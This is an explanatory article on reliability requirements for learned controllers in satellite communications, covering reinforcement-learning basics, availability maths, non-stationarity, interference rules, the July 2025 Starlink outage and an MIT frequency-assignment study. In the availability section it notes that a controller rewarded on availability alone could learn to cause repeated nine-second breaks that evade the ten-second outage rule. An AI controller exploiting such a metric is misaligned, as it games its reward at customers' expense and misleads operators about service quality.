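# Reliability requirements for machine-learning controllers in satellite communications and other aerospace operations

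## Learned controllers and what reliability means in aerospace

A learned controller makes operating decisions using a rule produced by training, rather than one written by engineers as in a conventional controller. The rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Aerospace researchers have trained controllers to allocate radio frequencies among satellite beams, adjust a radio on the International Space Station, steer balloons in the stratosphere, rotate a small satellite in orbit and keep unmanned aircraft from colliding.

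Learned controllers are appealing largely because they are fast. New satellite constellations have thousands of beams and customers whose demand fluctuates widely, and *Applicability and Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Satellite Frequency Plan Design* (Garau Luis, Crawley and Cameron, 2020) argues that a trained network can produce an answer in time where older optimisation methods struggle to. That answer is harder to trust than a conventional program's, because engineers can read the program line by line but can learn almost nothing about what a network will do from its weights. Reliability requirements are the conditions such a component must meet, and the evidence its makers must produce, before an operator, customer or regulator lets it act.

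### How training produces a policy

Engineers describe the controller's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P and a reward function R. For example, a controller might divide a communications satellite's bandwidth every minute among radio beams that each serve one patch of ground. The state s is the demand in every beam at that minute and any data still waiting from earlier. The action a is the division the controller picks. P(s' | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s' if the controller takes action a in state s. Unserved data waits in a queue, so allocating too little bandwidth now makes the state worse a minute later. R(s, a) scores the step, for instance as the data delivered minus a penalty for interference between neighbouring beams. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that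 the present state contains everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next.

A policy, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions. It may fix one action for each state or give each action a probability π(a | s). The best policy is the one with the largest expected discounted return,

r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one. At γ = 0.1 almost nothing beyond the current step matters.

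If a task has only a few dozen states, the policy can be a table. Demand across a whole satellite has far too many combinations for a table, so deep reinforcement learning (DRL) uses a neural network instead. Training starts from random weights and usually runs in a simulator. The network receives a state, the algorithm picks an action (at first often a random one, to explore), and the simulator returns a reward and the next state. In Q-learning, one of the main families of methods, the network estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s. The algorithm compares this estimate with r + γ max Q(s', a'), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that led to good returns. If training goes well, the policy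 scores highly in the simulator after many thousands of these steps.

Only the reward defines the controller's goal during training, so if the penalty for interference is too low, even a perfectly trained policy will increase throughput by causing more interference. The weights also reflect only the situations the simulator produced. If demand follows a pattern unlike any in training, the network still outputs an allocation, with no built-in warning that the input is unfamiliar.

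### Frozen policies and policies that go on learning

The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry write common standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) separates offline learning, in which developers freeze the model at the end of development, from online learning, in which data from operation can keep changing the model's parameters. Reinforcement-learning researchers also use "offline" to mean training on recorded logs instead of live interaction, as in *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron, 2021).

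A frozen policy still reacts to what it observes. If demand in a beam rises, the allocation changes, but the mapping from demand to allocation stays fixed. Evidence that testers gather in March therefore still concerns the same policy in September. However, the mapping cannot adapt if the satellite's surroundings change and it no longer suits them.

A policy that keeps learning might adapt to changed conditions, but not immediately. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) addresses this delay, when decisions must be made before a new policy can be learned. Continued learning also weakens the evidence of reliability, because each update produces a controller slightly different from the one that was tested. Operators can instead retrain the controller on the ground, test it again and upload a new frozen version, but each upload then needs its own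 reliability case.

### Reliability and its neighbours

Engineers have separate terms for the many qualities people mean when they call a machine "reliable". ECSS's *Glossary of terms* (2023) defines reliability as an item's ability to do its required job under given conditions throughout a given interval, and availability as its ability to be in a working state when someone needs it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines them more briefly as continuity of correct service and readiness for correct service. For the imaginary satellite, reliability over a month is the probability that the controller completes the month without a failed allocation, and availability is the share of the month in which customers have service.

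Safety is a separate property. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. The ECSS defines it as a state in which risk stays within an acceptable level, including the risks of injury, damage to property and pollution of outer space. A controller that switched off every beam at the slightest uncertainty would be very safe but useless. Protective designs often sacrifice some service for safety too, though to a lesser degree. Service can be reduced by a safety cage, which surrounds the learned component with conventional checks that block dangerous outputs, or by run-time assurance, which hands control to a simpler trusted controller before the system crosses a limit.

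In the machine-learning handbook, robustness means performing the intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown, and responding similarly to similar inputs. If a ground terminal reports demand 1 per cent too high, a robust controller's allocation should barely change. If the terminal sends meaningless data, service on the other beams should not degrade. A controller can be reliable without being robust, because reliability is defined only "under given conditions". It can perform excellently within those conditions and fail easily just outside them, and with a trained network nobody can be sure where the boundary lies.

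ECSS defines dependability as the extent to which people can justifiably trust an item to fulfil its function. Its main components are reliability, availability and maintainability, and engineers have to consider it together with safety. Avižienis and colleagues treat safety as part of dependability. By their criterion, a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. People have to decide what is acceptable, and for the satellite this will differ between a film download and an emergency call.

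For a system that alternates between working and recovering, long-run availability has a simple formula:

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A is the fraction of time in service. MTBF, the mean time between failures, here means the average period of correct operation before a failure. MTTR, the mean time to repair, is the average time from a failure until service resumes. Suppose one satellite works for 2,000 hours on average and then takes 2 hours to recover. Its availability is 2,000 / 2,002, or 99.9 per cent. A second satellite works for only 20 hours on average but recovers in 72 seconds (0.02 hours), so its availability is 20 / 20.02, also 99.9 per cent. Each is out of service for a little under nine hours a year, but the first has four or five interruptions in that time and the second has more than four hundred. If failures occur at a constant rate, the probability of a full day without one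 is e^(−24/2000), about 0.99, for the first satellite and e^(−24/20), about 0.30, for the second.

ECSS's *Availability analysis* (2008) defines MTBF as the mean time from one failure to the next, including the repair, so using it in the availability formula counts the repair twice. The formula needs what ECSS calls mean up time. ECSS's MTTR covers only the repair, not the wait before work starts. If the first satellite's 2-hour repair follows a 10-hour wait for a decision on the ground, customers lose service for 12 hours and availability falls to 2,000 / 2,012, or 99.4 per cent.

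An outage can also occur without broken hardware. The same standard lists several other possible causes, including recoveries from safe mode (a minimal configuration in which a spacecraft can wait for help), manoeuvres, eclipses and delays in switching to redundant equipment. It also requires a project to define where normal behaviour ends and failure begins. This is mostly obvious for a transmitter, but it takes judgement for a controller that serves 97 of 100 beams well, and the reliability figure depends on that judgement.

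### Change over time, and three things that resemble it

The decision process above has fixed transition and reward functions, P and R. Standard reinforcement-learning methods assume this, and *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) states the assumption explicitly. In a non-stationary process, at least one of the two functions changes over time. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) defines such a process as one whose transition and reward functions depend on the decision epoch t, so P(s' | s, a) becomes P_t(s' | s, a) and R(s, a) becomes R_t(s, a). In the simplest version, which *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) uses, one pair of functions holds until time T_0, a second pair holds until T_1, and so on.

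Varying demand is not enough. For example, a single beam could serve an island where demand in any minute is either low or high.

- **Random demand.** Each minute, low demand turns high with probability 0.1, this year and next year alike. Nobody can predict the next jump, but the odds are constant and a policy can learn them. The environment is stationary.
- **Hidden demand.** Jumps happen when a cruise ship docks, and the controller receives demand reports but no harbour timetable. The rule is constant; part of the state is missing. This is partial observability.
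- **Shifted demand.** The simulator used a jump probability of 0.1, and on the real island it is 0.3 from the first day and stays there. Nothing changes during service. Training and use simply differ, which is distribution shift.
- **Drifting demand.** The probability is 0.1 at launch and creeps upwards every month as hotels open. Now P_t depends on t, and the environment is non-stationary.

How a case is classified depends on what the state includes. If the harbour timetable is an input, the second case becomes an ordinary stationary problem. Lecarpentier and Rachelson note that their process can be viewed as stationary if time is added to the state. This works well for a daily cycle, because a controller with a clock can learn that evenings are busy. It helps much less for the hotels, because no training run contains real data from next year. Garau-Luis and colleagues list non-stationarity,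 partial observability and randomness as separate challenges for DRL, but warn that one can be a consequence of another.

Drift also produces distribution shift, as conditions in service move away from those in training, but distribution shift can occur without drift. Garau Luis and colleagues use the term "non-stationarity" for a test in which average demand per beam is higher than in training. "Distribution shift" is more precise, because demand does not drift during the test.

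*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes changes in the transition function P_t or the reward function R_t, which can alter the best policy, from changes in how often each state occurs, which cannot. If busy states become common but each action still has the same consequences in each state, the best policy does not change. The trained network may still fail because it is an approximation fitted mostly to quiet states, but broader training could fix that. If P_t or R_t changes, even a perfect policy can become outdated.

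A requirement about change must also state how much change it covers. Lecarpentier and Rachelson limit the speed of change, so that the functions cannot jump between steps. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* instead limits the total change between training and use. The second limit is easier to test on a frozen policy, because testers can set the simulator to the edge of the permitted change. This test would miss a controller that copes with both end points but performs poorly during a sudden transition between them.

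### What a failure-free record proves

Suppose a controller has run n trials without a failure. If each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure probability were higher than this bound, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

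| Failure-free trials n | Upper bound 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | Shortcut 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 0.0295 | 0.0300 |
| 1,000 | 0.00299 | 0.00300 |

Small failure targets therefore need very long test records. Assessors of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Supporting such a figure at 99 per cent confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). The formula, with 0.01 in place of 0.05, gives about 46,000. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per hour, for which the shortcut gives three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years of flying.

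All of this depends on the trials being independent, having the same failure probability and coming from real operating conditions. Sixty consecutive minutes of one quiet night are closer to a single trial than to sixty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out that driving data can also cluster by route and weather and contain correlated failures. The assumption of a constant failure probability is just as fragile. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes it for a finished version of a self-driving car in unchanging surroundings, and counts a thorough retraining of a machine-learning component, or a move to another country, as a change that needs separate treatment.

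Non-stationarity breaks the argument even when the testing was done properly. Suppose the satellite controller never fails at ordinary demand but fails in one heavy-demand minute out of twenty, and heavy demand fills 1 per cent of all minutes. Its failure probability is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Testers sample 3,000 minutes at random and find no failures, which has a probability of about 22 per cent. They correctly report an upper bound of 0.001. Two years later the network's weights are unchanged, but heavy demand fills 40 per cent of minutes, so the failure probability is 0.02, twenty times the bound.

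If trial i has its own failure probability p_i, the chance of no failures in n trials is the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). A failure-free record therefore limits only the average of p_1 to p_n, to about 3/n. It doesn't limit p_(n+1) unless there are other grounds for expecting future operation to resemble the test period.

*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) says that a service history can count as evidence only if the environment triggers errors at random, is representative of the intended use and does not change significantly. It then examines the inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was reused in Ariane 5 with reduced testing because of its good record. Ariane 5 had greater horizontal acceleration, and on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, a data conversion failed and both the primary and back-up computers crashed. Schäbe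 and Braband generously credit the software with error-free operation on all 116 Ariane 4 missions up to 2003. Statistically, even that record would only put the failure probability below about 2.5 per cent per mission, and only for Ariane 4's flight path, so it was not evidence of reliability on Ariane 5's different trajectory.

Discarding old evidence is also wasteful, and statisticians have tried to work out how much it should still count. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. Their assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then count as much as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. That ratio depends on the numbers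 they assumed. A more important limitation for satellites is that the method relies on a belief that the new conditions are no worse, and an operator whose network is filling up has no grounds for that belief.

### Verification, validation and the force of documents

In ECSS's glossary, verification demonstrates with objective evidence that a product meets its specifications and is free of defects. Validation, which must come after verification, demonstrates that the product can accomplish its intended use in the environment where it will operate. Suppose a satellite's specification requires the controller to serve 99 per cent of requested data up to a certain total load. A controller that meets this requirement passes verification, but it should fail validation if the unserved 1 per cent always falls on the same remote island. Avižienis and colleagues' definition of failure covers such cases,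 since it includes service that goes wrong because the specification described the function inadequately. The danger is greater than usual with DRL because the reward acts as a second specification, which may not agree with the written one.

The meaning of "validation" varies between communities. Machine-learning developers use "validation data" to tune a model's settings before the final test. The machine-learning handbook defines validation as a process to confirm that the data, the model and the finished system completely implement their requirements, which is close to the glossary's definition of verification. Only the glossary defines validation primarily in terms of the real operating environment.

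Documents that set out such duties differ in force. In ECSS's terms, a handbook is non-normative, which means it offers background, advice and recommendations but no requirements. A standard is normative and contains requirements, marked by the word "shall", where "should" marks a recommendation. Examples are ECSS's *Dependability* (2017), which sets dependability requirements for space systems, and the availability standard, under which every availability requirement must be quantitative and have a method of verification. Such a standard binds a company only when a customer writes it into a contract, and the parties may tailor it by selecting, changing or adding requirements. A binding rule comes from a public authority with legal power and applies to everyone within its scope, whatever their contracts contain. An authority can also accept an industry standard as one way of complying with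 its rule, which gives the standard a force it lacks by itself. Drafts and research proposals have no such force.

Learned controllers fit badly into this scheme. ECSS states in its handbook that the existing software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms, not learning systems. European space projects therefore have only non-binding guidance written for trained components, since the standards that a contract can make binding were not written for such components.

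## What a satellite communications network must guarantee

A satellite operator has the same duties to its customers and to other spectrum users whether engineers programmed or trained the network's controller. Customers pay for a connection that works almost all the time. Regulators limit the energy that satellites may send into other people's receivers, and can require an operator to switch a transmitter off. These duties can conflict, because the easiest way to strengthen a weak connection is often to transmit at higher power.

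### What the controller decides

A geostationary satellite orbits above the equator in step with the Earth's rotation, so a dish on the ground can point at it permanently. A satellite 550 km up moves at about 7.6 km/s. If a customer's dish can only use satellites at least 25 degrees above the horizon, each one is usable for at most about four and a half minutes, when it passes directly overhead. The network therefore has to hand the customer over to another satellite more than a dozen times an hour.

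The controller of a low-orbit network makes several other kinds of decision too, at very different speeds. The time scales below are rough.

| Decision | What forces a new choice | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Power of each beam | Rain, distance to the satellite | Seconds |
| Frequency of each beam | Demand, interference between neighbours | Seconds to hours |
| Beam pointing | Satellite motion, location of customers | Under a second to minutes |
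| Handover | A satellite leaving the usable part of the sky | Minutes |
| Routing | Changing links, congestion | Seconds to minutes |
| Gateway, the ground station that connects satellites to the terrestrial network | Satellite motion, weather, faults | Minutes, or seconds after a fault |

The choices affect each other. If a gateway closes, its traffic moves to other gateways, the satellites within reach of those gateways carry more of it, and beams that had spare bandwidth a minute earlier run short.

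### Availability in hours and minutes

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, recommends availability objectives for an imaginary standard link, which designers use as a guide for real ones. Its *Availability objectives for hypothetical reference digital paths in the fixed-satellite service* (2008) covers links below 15 GHz and separates outages caused by equipment from those caused by propagation, the signal's passage through the atmosphere. *Availability objectives for hypothetical reference circuits and hypothetical reference digital paths* (2005), written mainly for telephone traffic, allows more equipment failure than the 2008 recommendation. ITU lists the 2005 recommendation as in force.

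| Part of the link | Availability | Outage allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation, links up to about 2 Mbit/s | 99.9% | 8.76 hours |
| Propagation, faster links | 99.96% | 3.5 hours |
| All equipment (2008) | 99.89% | 9.6 hours |
| All equipment (2005) | 99.8% | 17.5 hours |
| Satellite equipment alone (example) | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| Each earth station (example) | 99.95% | 4.4 hours |

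The 2008 equipment allowance of 0.11 per cent equals the sum of the example figures, 0.01 per cent for the satellite and 0.05 per cent for each of two earth stations. A faster link that used up both its equipment and propagation allowances would be out of service for 0.15 per cent of the year, or about 13 hours. ITU also sets an objective of 20 outages a year, excluding short rain fades that end by themselves.

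Under both recommendations, an outage begins only after ten consecutive seconds of fault and ends only after ten consecutive good seconds. A controller that repeatedly broke a connection for nine seconds and restored it for nine would leave the customer offline half the time, yet recorded availability would be 100 per cent. ITU covers such short breaks in separate error-performance objectives, so a reward based on availability alone would not penalise them, and a controller could learn to cause them. The rule can also lower a controller's recorded availability, because an outage that has already begun cannot end while the controller keeps switching satellites and interrupting the signal every eight seconds.

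Commercial contracts set their own figures. In one example from practice in the 2005 recommendation, circuits for public telephone traffic had a design standard of 99.96 per cent a year or better. Neither recommendation covers the frequencies near 18 and 20 GHz that newer broadband networks also use, where rain weakens signals more.

### Interference limits as hard constraints

An hour of lost service mostly concerns the operator and its customers, but interference harms people outside that contract, and the rules against it are binding. Under the Radio Regulations, an international treaty reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Radioreglement 1979* (2023), every station must operate without causing harmful interference to other services that comply with the treaty. Harmful interference includes any interference that endangers the functioning of a radionavigation service, according to ITU's *Radio Interference*.

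Low-orbit networks that share frequencies with geostationary satellites also have numerical limits. A home dish aimed at a geostationary television satellite picks up energy from any low-orbit satellite that passes close to its line of sight. Equivalent power flux density (EPFD) measures this energy. eCFR's *Satellite Communications*, the online text of the US rules, defines it as a sum over all the network's transmitters visible from the receiver:

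EPFD = 10 log₁₀ Σ [ 10^(P_i/10) × G_t(θ_i) / (4π d_i²) × G_r(φ_i) / G_r,max ]

P_i is the power fed to satellite i's antenna, in decibels (dB) relative to one watt. G_t(θ_i) describes how strongly that antenna radiates towards the receiver, and d_i is the distance between them. The last fraction is the receiving dish's sensitivity in the satellite's direction divided by its sensitivity straight ahead. The logarithm gives the result in decibels, where 3 dB is a doubling and 10 dB a factor of ten. If eight satellites contribute equally, the total is 9 dB higher than for one, so one satellite's transmissions are not enough to check compliance.

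The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates satellite communications in the United States. The FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026) describes three ways operators stay below the limits. They use fewer beams on the same frequency in the same place, they keep a satellite from transmitting when it comes within a certain angle of the path to a geostationary satellite, and they reduce power. Each one reduces the controller's options.

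Engineers could add a penalty for breaking the limit to a learned controller's reward, but the best policy will still break the limit whenever the reward for extra traffic exceeds the penalty. A very large penalty removes that incentive, but a neural network can still output an allocation that breaks the limit in an unfamiliar case. With a hard constraint, conventional software calculates the EPFD that each proposed allocation would cause and rejects any that would exceed the limit, regardless of reward.

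The limits are also changing. ITU members adopted them in 2000, using satellite designs proposed in the late 1990s, and the FCC now considers them far too strict. On 30 April 2026 it adopted an alternative for operations in the United States. A low-orbit network without an agreement with a geostationary operator would have to show that:

- it reduces average throughput by no more than 3 per cent on geostationary links that adapt their coding and modulation to conditions;
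- it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to any geostationary link's unavailability;
- on links that cannot adapt, its interference stays at least 10.5 dB below the noise (about 9 per cent of the noise power) for 80 per cent of the time;
- its satellites keep at least 3 degrees away from the geostationary arc.

A tenth of a percentage point of availability is 8.76 hours a year, which is all the downtime that a 99.9 per cent objective allows. The FCC expects a much smaller effect on earth stations built for high availability.

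Most of the order took effect on 13 July 2026, including a duty to coordinate in good faith, but the FCC indefinitely delayed the two paragraphs that let operators use the new tests in place of the EPFD limits. The television company DirecTV had asked the FCC in June to reconsider, according to the FCC's *Petitions for Reconsideration of Action in Proceeding* (2026). In January the FCC had already let SpaceX, which runs the Starlink network, exceed the limits in the United States, with eight beams serving the same place on one frequency and an avoidance angle of 4 degrees. Amazon received a similar waiver in February. Elsewhere, the ITU limits still apply except in countries that have agreed to let operators exceed them. The ITU was still conducting technical studies of the limits in April 2026, when the United States submitted *Proposed updates to technical studies in response to WRC-23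 minutes* (2026) to it, but the results will have no regulatory consequences at the ITU's 2027 conference.

The limits on a controller may therefore differ on either side of a border, which a low-orbit satellite's track crosses at about 7 km/s. The permitted actions can also change when a waiver takes effect, without any physical change. If a policy was trained when only one satellite could serve an area on a given frequency, its training did not cover coordinating eight satellites.

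ITU's software for checking compliance assumes that an operator always serves a location from the satellite with the worst geometry, often the one nearest the geostationary arc. The FCC objects that no operator is likely to work like this, and cites a study in which the method kept a network as much as 30 dB below the short-term limits in part of one band. Staying that far below the limits sacrifices a lot of capacity. But a calculation that holds for the worst choice of satellite holds for every selection policy, including that of a retrained controller. If an operator instead gets approval using a realistic model of how its controller picks satellites, retraining the controller could invalidate the approval.

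Operators must also be able to stop a satellite's transmissions. The Radio Regulations, as quoted by the International Amateur Radio Union (IARU, 2019), require space stations to have devices that ensure "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" when the rules call for it. The US rule in FindLaw's *Cessation of emissions* requires "definite cessation" and mentions ground commands, timers and battery life as possible means. The IARU adds, as good engineering practice and not as law, that the shut-off should work independently of all other systems. This is sensible advice for a learned controller, because if the stop command reached the transmitter only through a neural network, nobody could be sure that the transmitter would stop.

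### Six contingencies

A controller has very little time to respond to rain fade. A 3 dB fade halves the received power, and if that makes the link unusable, an outage begins after ten seconds. ITU's two recommendations show how much the problem varies with climate and frequency. The margin in the table is the spare signal strength a link needs to reach 99.96 per cent availability.

| Location | 3 dB fades of 10 s or more per year, 11 GHz / 14 GHz | Margin needed, 11 GHz / 14 GHz |
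|---|---|---|
| Near Geneva | 76 / 222 | 2.3 dB / 4.0 dB |
| Near New York | 222 / 539 | 4.8 dB / 8.2 dB |
| Near Miami | 980 / 2,250 | 9.7 dB / 16.3 dB |

Near Geneva, a 3 dB fade at 11 GHz has about a 25 per cent chance of lasting a full minute, so a controller that takes a minute to respond is too late for about three fades in four. The controller can switch to slower, more robust coding, use another gateway if the rain is over the gateway, or raise the power. Rain is local, so if the controller raises the power, a nearby receiver outside the rain gets the full increase as interference. A policy trained on Geneva's weather would meet about thirteen times as many of these fades at 11 GHz near Miami.

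A network can lose a gateway with or without warning. Twice a year, the Sun passes behind a satellite as seen from an earth station and interferes with its signal for a few minutes. Operators can predict this, and ITU describes how the satellite operator INTELSAT transferred network control beforehand from a master station to a distant second one. A flood or an equipment fault can disable a gateway without warning, and the controller then has seconds to find other routes. After restoring the connections, it must also manage the remaining gateways under a combination of loads that may never have occurred in training.

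When a satellite fails, the controller has to remove it from the list of available satellites at once. The loss of a geostationary satellite can leave a region without service until a replacement takes over. In low orbit, another satellite arrives within minutes and can take over, provided the controller has registered the failure. If the controller keeps assigning customers to the failed satellite, the outage moves with it around the Earth.

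Solar storms are harder to handle than isolated failures because they affect many satellites together. They can upset electronics, disturb radio signals in the upper atmosphere and increase the drag on low satellites. Radiation from a flare travels at the speed of light and arrives in about eight minutes, so seeing the flare gives no advance warning. The cloud of charged particles that causes the largest magnetic disturbances usually takes one to several days, which leaves time to postpone software changes and prepare spare capacity. A policy trained in a simulator where satellites fail one at a time and at random would not be prepared for a solar storm.

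Demand surges usually develop over minutes. The FCC calls peak congestion low-orbit operators' "most acute and recurring technical challenge". When demand exceeds capacity, some users will get less than they need, and a controller rewarded for total throughput will favour customers with strong links over an ambulance crew with a weak one. People therefore have to set the priorities beforehand rather than leave them to the controller. A surge may also coincide with other problems. A hurricane, for example, can cut mobile networks on the ground, send their users to the satellites and weaken the satellite links with rain, all at the same time.

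A controller working from stale telemetry can calculate a satellite's present position from its orbit, even though the satellite moves about 76 km in ten seconds, but it can't tell whether a queue has filled or a transmitter has failed since the last report. Worse, a data feed that has frozen on its last values looks the same as a calm network. Each report therefore needs a time stamp, and the system must check the age of its reports before every decision and switch to a fallback if they are older than a set maximum.

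### The Starlink outage of 24 July 2025

Starlink lost service around the world at about 19:00 GMT on 24 July 2025. It had roughly 8,000 satellites at the time, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Starlink Says Network Restored After Outage* (2025), and more than 6 million users in about 140 countries and territories, according to Daily Maverick (2025). ISPreview's *Starlink Says Global Broadband Outage Caused by Internal Software Failure* (2025) reported that the outage affected all terminals, business and residential. SpaceX did not say how many subscribers were affected. The tracking site Downdetector received as many as 61,000 reports, but that includes only people who complained there.

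In a post reproduced in Engadget's *Starlink outage* (2025), Michael Nicolls, Starlink's vice president of engineering, wrote that service had mostly recovered after about 2.5 hours and attributed the outage to a "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network". Measurements by ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, fit this account. Terminals reconnected gradually and with no clear regional pattern, as they might if the software that sets up routes were restarting across the whole constellation. Automate Life, citing Reuters, later attributed the failure to an upgrade of Starlink's computing clusters on the ground. This is plausible but less well supported than Nicolls's statement. Neither SpaceX nor any of these outlets named a learned controller as the cause.

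The outage used about 29 per cent of the yearly downtime allowance at 99.9 per cent availability and 71 per cent at 99.96 per cent. At 99.99 per cent, ITU's example for satellite equipment, it used almost three years' allowance. A customer with no other interruptions that year would still have had 99.97 per cent availability. Forrester's *What The Starlink Outage Reveals About Satellite Dependability* called it Starlink's longest outage as a commercial service up to then. An annual average per customer does not show that everyone lost service at the same moment, which matters to anyone who keeps a second Starlink terminal as a backup.

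Thousands of satellites did not help, because they all depended on the same software. Suppose a customer can see k satellites, each out of action for a fraction q of the time, independently of the others, and shared control software is out of action for a fraction c. The customer's total unavailability is

U = c + (1 − c) q^k

With three satellites in view and q = 0.01, the satellites alone would cause an outage of about 32 seconds a year. If the shared software is down for 2.5 hours a year, c is 0.000285 and the total outage is 2.5 hours and 32 seconds. A fourth satellite would cut the 32 seconds to less than one second but would not change the 2.5 hours.

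A learned controller can be a shared point of failure even if every satellite carries its own copy, because copies with identical weights make the same mistake when they receive the same input. A second control centre protects against a flood or Sun interference at the first, but not against a faulty policy that both centres run. To protect against a faulty policy, the operator needs a fallback that works differently and a way to introduce new versions to part of the network first.

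### Machine learning in live resource management

Satellite operators automate the allocation of capacity to customers, using what the FCC describes as "a complex, global resource management system". The FCC does not attribute any part of such a system to machine learning, and conventional optimisation software could perform the whole task. SpaceX's tests on a working network before its 2026 waiver measured interference from a particular satellite configuration, not the reliability of a trained policy. Neither account shows that any operator uses a learned controller for live allocation, either in regular service or on trial.

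## A frequency-assignment controller tested on higher demand than it was trained for

In 2020 Garau Luis and colleagues at MIT, with funding from the satellite operator SES, trained neural networks to decide which part of the radio spectrum each beam of a constellation should use. They trained and tested the networks in simulation, on a model of SES's O3b mPower constellation in medium Earth orbit. For the test, they raised customers' demand above the training level and counted how many beams the networks could still place in the spectrum. The group has since turned to conventional optimisation for the same task, but the test is still a useful example of what raising demand in this way can and can't establish.

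### The grid and its two kinds of constraint

The study represents the spectrum as a grid. The columns are N_FS frequency slots of equal width. A satellite can use the same slots several times, and each reuse comes in two polarisations, left-handed and right-handed, depending on which way the radio wave rotates. Each combination of reuse and polarisation is a frequency group, and the N_FG groups are the rows. Each beam needs a fixed number of consecutive slots, and the controller picks its row and first slot.

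Certain pairs of beams must not overlap. An intra-group constraint applies to two beams that use the same satellite at some point in its orbit, and forbids overlap within one row. An inter-group constraint applies to beams that point at nearby places, and is stricter because it forbids overlap in every row with the same polarisation. The controller receives the list of constrained pairs in advance. Beams with no constraint between them can share cells, so a plan for 100 beams can fit into a grid of 80 cells.

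A small case can be worked by hand. Take four groups, four slots and four beams that need two slots each. Beams A, B and C serve neighbouring towns, so every pair of them has an inter-group constraint. Beam D is far away but sometimes shares a satellite with A. This plan satisfies everyone:

| Group | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reuse 1, left) | A | A | B | B |
| 2 (reuse 1, right) | C | C | | |
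| 3 (reuse 2, left) | D | D | | |
| 4 (reuse 2, right) | | | | |

Once A has slots 1 and 2, B can't use those slots in group 1 or group 3. After B takes slots 3 and 4, C has no room left in either left-handed group and moves to group 2. D must avoid A's slots only in group 1, so it can use slots 1 and 2 in group 3.

Suppose the controller puts A in slots 2 and 3 of group 1, and B in slots 2 and 3 of group 2. Neither choice breaks a constraint, but C can then use only slots 1 and 4, which are not adjacent. The controller has placed three of the four beams when it could have placed all four.

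If demand doubles, each beam needs a full row. A blocks the left polarisation for its neighbours and B blocks the right, so no planner can find room for C. Three out of four is then the best possible result, although it would be a poor one at normal demand.

### One beam at a time

With 4 groups, 20 slots and 100 beams, there are 80^100 possible plans, or about 2 × 10^190. Garau Luis and colleagues made the problem manageable by assigning one beam per step, so the network chooses among only 80 cells each time. Each training episode produces a complete plan for all the beams.

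They compared two action spaces. In the "grid" version, the agent (the trained policy) chooses a cell directly. In the "tetris-like" version, the simulator places the beam at random, and the agent moves it up, down, left or right until it chooses the action "new", which fixes the beam in place and brings in the next one. This version needs only five actions regardless of the grid's size, but each beam can take many steps.

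The network's input is the state, represented as a stack of grid-shaped layers. One layer marks the cells that conflict with the current beam, and tetris-like agents also receive a layer showing the beam's current position. An optional lookahead layer describes the remaining beams, for instance their number or how much of the spectrum they will make unavailable.

If B(s_t) is the number of beams in place without a violation, the most successful reward was simply the change in that number:

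r_t = B(s_t) − B(s_(t−1))

The agent receives a reward of 1 for a good placement. The researchers also tried a reward given only at the end of the plan, and one based on completing the rest of the plan at random. Tetris-like agents get a small penalty for every move, which stops them from moving one beam indefinitely.

The best agents used a discount factor of 0.1, which makes them nearly greedy. In the hand-worked case, the loss of C comes two steps after the agent places A, so it would count for only 1 per cent of its value when the agent chose A's slots. The lookahead layer can partly compensate, because it gives the agent information about later beams when it chooses.

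### Results at the demand used in training

The researchers used 5,000 beams based on real data, with separate sets for training and testing. They trained 72 agents for the 100-beam case, one for each combination of action space, state, reward, discount factor and number of training beams. The best agent placed an average of 99.8 of the 100 beams, against 83.5 for a policy that picks cells at random. But 53 of the 72 agents did worse than random choice, including all 48 that used either of the two rewards the best agent did not use. Because 99.8 is the highest of 72 scores on the same test data, it probably slightly overstates the best agent's performance.

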